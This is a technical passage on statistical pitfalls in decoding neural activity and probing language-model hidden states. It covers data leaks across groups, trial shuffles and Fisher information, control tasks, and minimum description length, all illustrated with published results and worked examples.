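Held-out trials alone would not have prevented the false positives. Findling and colleagues chose their test trials at random from the whole session, so most fell between training trials with similar expectations and drift. A decoder could learn that one electrode state coincided with one block and use this to predict the test trials. An ordinary label shuffle would not have revealed the problem either, because slow drift cannot predict shuffled probabilities, which jump from trial to trial.

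By this test, 73 of 242 regions encoded the expectation, whereas about 12 would pass by chance at the 5% level. When Findling and colleagues added data from a second recording method and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 remained. These ranged from early visual areas to motor areas, so the expectation is widely encoded even by a strict standard.

Pseudosessions require a variable that the experimenter randomized. Researchers cannot generate a new sequence of an animal's spontaneous movements from the rules that produced the original, so they compare real sessions with one another.

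### Tokens from the same text

A language model's weights stay the same while a researcher collects hidden states, so the order of the texts makes no difference if the model processes each one separately. But the hidden states within one text are related, because the tokens share a topic and later hidden states depend on earlier tokens. Texts can also resemble one another, especially when researchers generate them from a template.

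Suppose a researcher takes 50 tokens from each of 100 documents and gives each *document* a label by tossing a coin. No probe should be able to predict these labels for new documents. But if the researcher assigns tokens to training and test sets at random, the probe can learn to identify each document by its topic and output its label, and it may score close to 100%. Permuting the labels token by token gives scores of around 50%, and with 1,000 test tokens, 95% of these scores fall below about 53%. The probe's score therefore looks highly significant even though the labels are random, because the shuffle removes the link between tokens and labels but also stops tokens from the same document sharing a label.

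The researcher can repair this in two ways. One is to permute the labels of whole documents, so that all the tokens in a document still share a label. The probe again scores close to 100%, which shows that its original score was no better than it gets with permuted labels. The other is to hold out whole documents for testing. The probe then can't recall their labels, and its accuracy falls to about 50%.

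Even then, the test has to count documents. With 20 held-out documents, a probe that gives every token in a document the same answer has a standard deviation of 11 points. It would exceed the token-by-token threshold of 53% about four times in ten by luck alone. (The example is invented and the figures are calculations, not published results.)

Several probing papers from 2026 measured how much such leaks matter and got very different results. The closest counterpart to slow drift is in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). The researchers gave language models long sequences of symbols from random processes with hidden states, then trained probes to predict the "belief state", the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states at each point. These probabilities change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between similar training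 positions. The leak inflated the scores only slightly. The median R² was 0.986 with a random split, 0.970 when the probe was trained on the start of a stretch and tested on the rest, and 0.976 on entirely new sequences.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also found almost no effect. Its probes detected errors in variants of a set of base problems, and keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models.

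*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control in which a probe should have found nothing of interest, yet its AUROC was close to 1. Some hidden states in the training set were bit-for-bit identical to hidden states in the test set. Keeping duplicates on the same side of the split removed the leak. Such exact copies are very unlikely in brain recordings because the recordings are noisy.

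A leak can also push accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe at layer 8 scored 24%, apparently because it gave each test example the label of its near-copy. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised the score to 56%.

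He and colleagues, who had compared probes with a model's own readout, ran into the problem with single words when they also trained probes to sort the rows of the unembedding into word categories. A vocabulary often contains several forms of a word, such as capitalized and lowercase versions. For 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category, the training set contained another form of the same word. After He and colleagues grouped these forms, accuracy for one category fell to exactly chance at every stage of training. Accuracy for most categories changed little, with a median drop of about 4 points at the end of training.

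Researchers need to hold out whole groups when a probe can decode an example's group from the hidden states and the group helps to predict the label. This is the case for documents whose examples all share a label, and for pairs whose two examples have opposite labels. If an experimenter assigns a label at random to each example within a group, group membership doesn't help to predict the label, and a random split gives a fair test of association.

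A claim about *new* groups still requires new groups in the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, sorted its constructed stories into eight scenario types and tested each probe on a type absent from its training data. This test is close to cross-condition generalization.

### What neurons share from trial to trial

A trial shuffle leaves every label in place and is meant to remove *noise correlation*, the tendency of neurons to vary together from trial to trial while the stimulus stays the same. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes permuting the order of the trials for each stimulus, separately for each neuron. If two neurons respond to the same picture with 5, 7 and 9 spikes and with 4, 6 and 8 spikes on three trials, the shuffle might reorder the second neuron's responses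 as 8, 4 and 6. Each neuron keeps its mean and spread, but high counts in one no longer go with high counts in the other.

Magri and colleagues warn that the word "noise" in "noise correlation" can mislead, since the shared variation may reflect interesting processes in the brain. They also distinguish noise correlation from *signal correlation*, a similarity between neurons in their average responses to different stimuli, which shuffling trials does not affect.

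To see what the shuffle does to a linear decoder, take a stimulus that varies continuously, such as the angle of a line. Let f′ be the vector that gives the change in each neuron's average response per unit change in the stimulus. Let Σ be the noise covariance matrix, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the shared variation of each pair elsewhere. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, define the *linear Fisher information* as

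I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

Linear Fisher information is one divided by the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus, so higher information means a more precise estimate. A decoder with weights w extracts (wᵀf′)² / (wᵀΣw) of this information, which is highest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹f′.

Two further quantities separate the effects of noise correlations on the code from their effects on the decoder. *I_shuffle* is the information in the population after a trial shuffle. The shuffle removes the correlations, so *I_shuffle* is the sum of f′ᵢ²/σᵢ² over the neurons, where σᵢ² is the variance of neuron i. *I_diag* is the information that a decoder trained on shuffled data extracts from the original data. The decoder's weights are f′ᵢ/σᵢ², so it ignores the correlations still present in the original data.

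With two neurons whose variances are both 1, the formulas give the following:

| f′ | Noise correlation | I | I_shuffle | I_diag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 2.78 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the top row, only one neuron responds to the stimulus. The other still helps because its noise is correlated with the first neuron's noise. The best decoder subtracts 0.8 times the other neuron's response from the first's, which reduces the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.36 (1/0.36 = 2.78). Kriegeskorte and Douglas's two-voxel example works the same way. Destroying or ignoring the correlation loses this benefit.

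When both neurons respond alike, as in the middle row, shared noise looks like a change in the stimulus. Shuffling removes the correlation and raises the information from 1.33 to 2. But a decoder that ignores the correlation loses no information, because adding the two responses is the best strategy with or without it. When the neurons respond in opposite ways, the best decoder subtracts one response from the other, which cancels much of the shared noise. The correlation then doubles the information, and a decoder trained on shuffled data still learns the right weights.

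So a change in accuracy after a trial shuffle does not show whether a decoder needs to account for correlations. I_shuffle can be higher or lower than I, while I_diag cannot exceed I.

### Whisker vibrations in the rat

*Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* (Adibi, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) applied both comparisons to recordings from the area that processes signals from a rat's whiskers. The researchers vibrated the whiskers of anaesthetized rats at twelve strengths, 100 times each. One decoder added up all the spikes. Another used the weights that best separated the strengths, given the neurons' variances and correlations. The researchers scored both decoders by how well they distinguished pairs of vibrations.

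A trial shuffle improved the simple sum by as much as 44% on average. It changed the optimal decoder by only 0.9% on average, with results for different populations ranging from a loss of 9.6% to a gain of 12.5%. Correlations still matter for the optimal decoder, which did well because it had taken them into account. When Adibi and colleagues trained it as if there were no correlations and applied it to the real responses, its performance dropped by up to 30%.

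The effect also depended on what the whiskers had felt just before. For groups of eight neurons, noise correlations reduced the optimal decoder's performance by 3.8% when no vibration came first, and by 14.6% after a strong one. Ignoring correlations, however, reduced performance less after a vibration. *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed photographs from neural activity in the retina and found that correlations had a statistically significant but minor effect. A result from one brain area or condition therefore doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

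Too few trials can distort these comparisons. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues found that a decoder needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to recover 90% of the true information. The decoder can miss more of the information after a shuffle. Correlated neurons often carry overlapping information, so slightly wrong weights do little harm, but shuffling removes this redundancy. A decoder may therefore underestimate the information in the shuffled data. Kanitscheider and colleagues instead calculate the information directly from the measured averages and covariances and correct for the number of trials. With 250 trials per stimulus, their estimate was within 11% of the true value, compared with 24% for the decoder.

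### Noise that looks like signal

With independent noise, every additional neuron makes the estimate more precise. *Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote et al., 2014) shows that only one kind of noise correlation limits how precise the estimate can become, and that removing correlations does not always add information. For each pair of neurons, these "differential correlations" are proportional to the product of the two neurons' sensitivities, f′ᵢf′ⱼ.

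Such correlations arise when the noise is already in the input. If noise in the eye makes a line seem tilted by one degree, every neuron in visual cortex responds as it would to a line that really was tilted that much. This noise "looks exactly like the signal" (*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*), so averaging over more neurons cannot remove it.

If ε is the variance of this inherited noise, the covariance matrix is Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ, where Σ₀ is the rest of the noise. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* derives the result:

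1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, or I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

Here I₀ is the information the population would have without the inherited noise. However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε.

Suppose each neuron adds 0.1 to I₀ and ε is 0.01, so the limit is 100. If the rest of the noise is independent, with a variance of 1 for each neuron, then:

| Neurons | I | I_shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
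| 10,000 | 91 | 999 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 9,990 |

With 10,000 neurons, the inherited noise removes about nine-tenths of the information, but the noise correlation between two neurons of equal sensitivity is only 0.001. Measuring a correlation that small would take about a million trials, which is why Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected differential correlations to be hard to detect directly. They found that they could detect the correlations' effect on information with relatively simple decoders. With 100 neurons, however, a trial shuffle would change the information by only about 10%.

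Studies of larger recordings disagree about whether the limit matters in practice. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reported signs of the limit. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. They found that the strongest shared noise was not aligned closely enough with the signal to set a limit. In one mouse, their model predicted that information would grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the population would multiply the information by about 1.4.

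This prediction extrapolates from patterns in the recorded neurons to much larger populations. It must fail at some point because, by the data processing inequality, the cortex cannot have more information about the picture than the retina sends. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that limit but leave it out of their theory. Their evidence is best read as showing that shared noise in the cortex had not yet limited the information in populations of the sizes they recorded.

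### Without noise

Shuffling trials changes nothing in a language model, because a given text always produces the same hidden state. The noise covariance is therefore zero, and the formula for Fisher information has no finite value. The following argument is an inference from the formulas and the architecture of language models, not a published result.

The formulas become useful again if variation among texts takes the place of noise. For a probe that separates true statements from false ones, f′ becomes the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, and Σ becomes the covariance of the hidden states *within* a class, which reflects differences in topic, length and wording. As with shattering dimensionality, the result depends on the choice of texts. A dataset about one topic usually varies less than a dataset about many, so the same model can have a higher I on the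 narrower dataset.

A researcher could carry out a version of the trial shuffle by permuting each entry of the hidden state separately among the texts of one class. But the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In a model like Llama, rotating all the hidden states and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged. In the two-neuron example with f′ = (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the correlated entries into uncorrelated ones with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The rotation leaves I at 2.78 but changes I_shuffle from 1 to 2.78. In a brain, single neurons are more plausible as the natural units, because each has its own synapses and its own noise.

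The idea behind I_diag works better as a comparison between two probes. The simpler probe uses the difference between the class averages as its weights and ignores covariance. The other uses the optimal weights, Σ⁻¹ times that difference. Rotating the hidden states does not change either probe's accuracy. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, the difference-of-means probe would score 69% in the example above and the covariance-aware probe 80%. With f′ = (1, 1) and a correlation of 0.5, both would score 72%.

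A large gap between the two probes shows that texts in the same class vary along the direction that separates the averages, and that other directions can help cancel this variation. The gap doesn't show whether the model cancels it in the same way.

The covariance-aware probe also needs far more data. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. By the condition Kanitscheider and colleagues give for their direct estimate, a researcher would need more than 2,049 texts per class just to make the measured covariance matrix invertible. With fewer texts, the researcher has to simplify the matrix or penalize large weights, and the difference-of-means probe may do better on held-out texts even if its weights are not the best possible. To tell whether there is too little data or the covariance isn't useful, the researcher can add texts and see whether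 the gap between the probes changes.

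## Control tasks and description length

A label shuffle does not measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by making the random labels repeat. Papers from 2026 still use these *control tasks*, but often in versions that no longer measure this.

### One random label for each word

Hewitt and Liang worked mainly on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. To build the control task, they

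1. drew one tag at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary, favouring common tags;
2. gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its context;
3. trained a new probe of the same kind on the same hidden states to predict these tags;
4. scored it on held-out sentences.

A control task might tag "dog" as a preposition in every sentence and "the" as a past-tense verb. Each word's tag is random and unrelated to any other word's, so the probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and memorize the tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

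A probe that memorized the tag of "dog" in training would tag the word correctly in every new sentence. If the labels were shuffled, the training occurrences of "dog" would have a random mixture of tags, so memorizing them would not help.

The hidden states came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. With the first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
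|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes' accuracies differ by at most 0.3 percentage points on the real tags but by almost 29 on the random ones. The large network could memorize nearly the whole vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo groups words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal, probably because a few common words make up much of any text. It could not memorize everything, because by Cover's count a linear decoder with ELMo's 1,024 inputs can fit arbitrary two-way labels for only about 2,000 data points.

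Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and penalties on large weights each improved it in some settings. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit network was more accurate than a simpler probe (92.3% against 89.0%), but its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might still prefer the network for this task, since simpler probes may be unable to read some information about syntax.

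They also used selectivity to question a common comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes had repeatedly predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

*Linear probes; the random-tag accuracy for the second layer follows from the other two figures.*

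The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe can identify words from it more easily. The first layer's small advantage on real tags may come from word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech. Selectivity makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it, because a probe that *can* memorize words may not have done so.

### How researchers use control tasks now

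Some recent papers follow the original method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each word in its part-of-speech data one random tag and relabels the training and test sets with these tags. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, did the same for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and reported 96% on the real tags and 63% on the random ones. They trained the control probe for the same number of steps as the real probe, which may have lowered the control score, since random tags take longer to learn.

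Other papers use the term "control task" more loosely. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of vision-language models, describes its control task as one with randomly shuffled gold labels and treats poor performance on it as support for the probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", without requiring the labels to repeat. A reader following this definition could easily shuffle the labels and wrongly believe that doing so had measured the probe's capacity.

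Results from such shuffles show why this is a mistake. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to sort prompts into three classes according to their evidence. With shuffled labels, accuracy was between 32.6% and 34.1% for every model, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Chance on a three-way task is about 33%, whatever the probe's capacity.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) calculates selectivity with random labels, notes that this version "does not measure probe capacity", and limits that capacity by using linear probes. When the control score stays at chance, selectivity is accuracy minus a constant, so the two rise by the same amount. Between the input and the end of the first layer of one model, average selectivity on three tasks rose by 26.70 points and raw accuracy by 26.71.

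Even true control tasks can produce negative selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity for twelve properties at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. For two properties, a word's depth in the grammatical tree and the length of its link to its parent word, selectivity was negative throughout. Hidden states identify the word clearly, which is all the control task requires, while depth and link length depend on the rest of the sentence. Probes still got better at predicting both properties during training, so a negative value means the real task is harder than memorizing words, not that the property is absent.

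The opposite happened with properties of word sequences, such as how often one token follows another. Wang and colleagues gave each sequence its own random value but put different sequences in the training and test sets. The control probe could not predict the values for new sequences, and its R² was negative, which is worse than always predicting the average. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so it came out higher than the real probe's score.

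In most of their tasks, however, the control score hardly changed during training, so the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the raw accuracy curve. Using selectivity instead of raw accuracy changed their conclusion about the order of events in training in only 2 of 24 cases. Control tasks matter more when a researcher compares different probes or layers than when a researcher uses the same probe to track one property over time.

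### Memorizing depends on the hidden states too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 by comparing the trained model with a copy whose weights were randomly reset. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and learns a series of vectors to place before the input so that the model itself outputs the tag.

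| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Reset GPT-2, real tags | Reset GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Small network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, which should mean that it does the most learning of its own. But on the reset model, its accuracy barely exceeded the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, while the ordinary probes learned much more. Resetting the weights also lowered all three methods' accuracy on random tags. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

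Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it does not measure the probe's capacity alone. This matters less when comparing probes on the same hidden states, where the representation is fixed. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers relied on this dependence, since the same kind of probe memorized fewer words from the second layer. Control accuracy is also harder to interpret for prompting, because the learned vectors change what GPT-2 computes, whereas an ordinary probe reads a hidden state that has already been computed.

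### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues, who had argued for using the most accurate probe available, objected to the design of control tasks. A control task gives each word one fixed label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although learning a language involves a lot of memorizing.

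The same preference can count against a rich representation. Suppose that linear probes find parts of speech with 97% accuracy in each of two layers. One layer also makes the exact word easy to read, so the control accuracy is 80%, while the other blurs similar words together, and its control accuracy is 60%. Selectivity is 17 for one and 37 for the other, but the layer with the lower score does not represent parts of speech any less well. It contains something else besides. (The figures are invented.)

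Selectivity helps readers judge how much a probe's accuracy proves, because accuracy proves less when the probe could have memorized the answers. But selectivity is the difference between accuracies on two different tasks, so a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy came from the representation and the rest from memorizing. A lookup table of real tags would fail on words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb. Real tags are also easier to learn than random ones because similar words tend to share them.

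Hewitt and Liang had some evidence that less selective probes can mislead. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", their large network often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suspected that the network had combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the word being part of a name, more readily than the linear probe could. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the network made fewer errors overall and so was less likely to mislead. Both points can be right, since the network shows more accurately what can be predicted from ELMo even though its errors are a worse guide to how ELMo organizes the information.

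### Changing the representation instead of the labels

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues proposed *control functions*, which keep the real labels and remove something from the hidden states. Their examples remove context by replacing each hidden state with a fixed vector for its word. The *gain* is the extra information in the original hidden state:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the label, R the hidden state and c the control function. They estimate the gain by subtracting the loss of a probe on R from the loss of a probe on c(R). Whereas selectivity concerns what a probe could memorize, the gain concerns what context adds to the word.

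With fastText vectors as the control, the gain for English part-of-speech tags was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the uncertainty about the tag. The gain was positive in only 5 of 11 languages. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on the sentence, the gain was positive in all 11 languages and reached 0.55 bits in English.

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of word vectors. Replacing the fastText vectors with an arbitrary vector for each word, with no built-in similarity between words, raised the English gain for parts of speech from 0.16 to 0.41 bits. In theory the gain should not have risen, because each arbitrary vector identifies a word, and the word determines its fastText vector. The estimated gain is therefore also affected by the probe's own error.

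Zhu and Rudzicz argued from a derivation that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent. If both use loss instead of accuracy, each differs from the information a researcher wants by the main probe's error minus the control probe's error, apart from constants. They also found that both controls favour similar choices, such as small probes, a light penalty on large weights and at least 24,000 training steps.

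The evidence for a closer match is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They call this agreement high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion agreed no better, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. This suggests that none of these measures ranks individual settings reliably.

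Their derivation also assumes, in its last step, that random labels are independent of the hidden states. That is true of a label shuffle but not of a control task, where the word determines the label and a probe can score over 90%. The control probe's error then reflects how badly it memorizes random tags, while under a control function it reflects how badly it learns real tags from word vectors. These need not be close. (This objection is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.)

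### Counting the bits

The large network scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, but accuracy doesn't measure how much more effort it took to learn the random tags. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring this effort as the length of a message. In their example, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to learn from the hidden states, she can send a short message.

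In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe at first, so the opening block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels already sent, and use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain after every block, and the total is

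L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the opening block and pᵢ the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

Suppose Alice has to send 1,000 labels, each "noun" or "verb". In one case the labels are real. In the other, each word is given a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The losses in this example are invented.

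| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real: bits per label | Real: total | Random: bits per label | Random: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.6 | 360 |
| All | | | **320** | | **740** |

Suppose also that after training on all 1,000 labels, both probes have a loss of 0.1 bits per label. If Bob already had the trained probes, sending him either set of labels would take 100 bits. Voita and Titov treat the remaining bits, 220 for the real labels and 640 for the random ones, as the description length of the probe. Final accuracy would be the same for both tasks, but the total description length differs because the random labels took longer to learn.

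Their *variational code* transmits the probe explicitly, along with the labels. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, which depends on how precisely each must be set, plus the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. Training minimizes this total, which removes units that add more bits to the description of the probe than they save on the labels.

Voita and Titov tested their variational and online codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using ELMo representations and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags of roughly 950,000 words without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

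| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Online code, real / random | Variational code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

*Code lengths are in kilobits.*

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's embedding and random tag are the same in every context, while its real tag may change. But the random tags needed a much longer code, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At the embedding layer, eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real tags.

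The variational code also produced much smaller probes for real tags than for random ones. At the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags and to 272 and 260 for random tags, or about 40,000 weights compared with 307,000. This partly answers a question that selectivity leaves open, because the probe for real tags evidently did not need the capacity that memorizing random tags requires.

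Selectivity is higher for ELMo's second layer than for its first, but the real part-of-speech tags have a shorter description length at the first. The two measures differ because the control task's random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, which raises its selectivity, while the description length of the real tags does not account for how easily words can be identified. Description length is the better measure of which layer makes parts of speech easier to learn.

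Description length is one answer to Pimentel and colleagues' call for a definition of "ease of extraction". But it doesn't depend only on the hidden states. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate penalty for a complex model. A short code also doesn't show why the labels were easy to learn. If every true statement in a dataset were longer than every false one, a probe would quickly learn to separate them by length, and the code would be very short.

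Researchers still use the method. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses an online code to measure how models represent features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses one for gender. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a forecasting model, combines the method with a control task and requires a selective probe to compress the real labels but not the control labels. Voita and Titov's probes would fail this test because they compressed the random tags 7- to 19-fold. The test makes sense only for random labels that don't repeat, since no probe can compress those.

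### Random labels for positions

Many probes of current models predict something other than a property of words, so memorizing words is not the main worry. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted the hidden state at each reasoning token into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They called a hidden state "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the hidden states were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

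Linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen across 25 tasks. But hidden states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do better than chance by working out how far the reasoning had got. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls for this:

- The *origin control* gives every position one random label, shared by all questions. All hidden states at token 10 might count as recovering and all those at token 11 as failed. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position.
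- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. If 40% of the hidden states at token 10 were recovering, 40% still are, but for randomly chosen questions. A probe can learn only how often each position succeeds.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
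| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

*All values are mean AUROCs, or differences between them, at one layer of each model.*

The origin control directly applies Hewitt and Liang's idea to positions instead of words. It shows that the probes can memorize arbitrary facts about positions to some extent. The within-position control tests more directly whether position explains the probes' success, because it keeps the positional pattern that might have revealed the answer. Its AUROC is close to 0.5, so position explains little of that success. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe was near chance.

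Neither control covers differences between questions. Easy questions probably have more recovering hidden states, and a probe might recognize an easy question at any position. The within-position shuffle breaks the link between a question and its labels, so such a probe would still beat it. Shuffling labels among the hidden states of one question would test this possibility, but would no longer preserve the effect of position. (This is an inference from the design.)

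*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a shuffle that preserves more of the structure. Its probes track a changing quantity through a sequence, and the control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. This resembles comparing a neuron with action values from a different session. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, the control stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% predicted from position alone, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

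### When every prompt is different

A probe for truth, deception or a user's age usually predicts one label per prompt. If no prompt occurs twice, a control task in the original sense is impossible, because a random label learned for one prompt doesn't apply to any other. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) ran a control task for probes that predict the answers to multiple-choice questions about images, and attributes any above-chance score on it to the probe's capacity. That reasoning holds only if the same items appear in both training and test, and Wang and colleagues' word sequences did not.

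One solution is to assign the random labels to something that recurs. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, in which a probe reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Few sentence openings repeat, so they gave a random label to each possible final token of an opening. Predicting the real label from the final token alone, by choosing the label most often paired with it, was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common label overall. Memorizing final tokens could therefore account for much of a good score.

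That calculation is a useful first step in general. Suppose a researcher has 20 statements about each of 50 cities and wants to probe for truth. Cities recur, so the researcher could toss a coin for each city, label all its statements accordingly, and hold out some statements about every city. A linear probe on 4,096 entries would probably learn these 50 labels almost perfectly, and selectivity would be near zero. But if exactly half of the statements about each city are true, knowing the city is no help in judging truth, and the low selectivity would be a false alarm. If the proportion of true statements varies from city to city, memorizing cities could explain part of the score. The researcher should choose the recurring item whose memorized labels would predict the real ones, and can skip the control if there isn't one. (The example and the rule are inferences, not published results.)

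Writing several paraphrases of each prompt would also create recurring items. The researcher could give all the paraphrases of a prompt the same random label and test the probe on paraphrases held out from training. With 300 prompts, though, a linear probe would almost certainly score well, because it can fit any labelling of that many points and paraphrases often have similar hidden states. The control would show that the probe can memorize prompts, which is irrelevant if the real test uses entirely new ones.

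On new prompts, the split between training and test data already prevents this kind of memorizing, provided that the test set has no near-copies of training prompts. Description length is still informative, because it measures how quickly the real labels become predictable and needs no random labels for comparison. The larger danger is that the classes differ in wording or format. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes one response for sentence-level properties, which is to build a dataset where the property does not help with the model's training task. This suits models trained for a single task better than general language models, for which almost any property of a text may help predict the next word.

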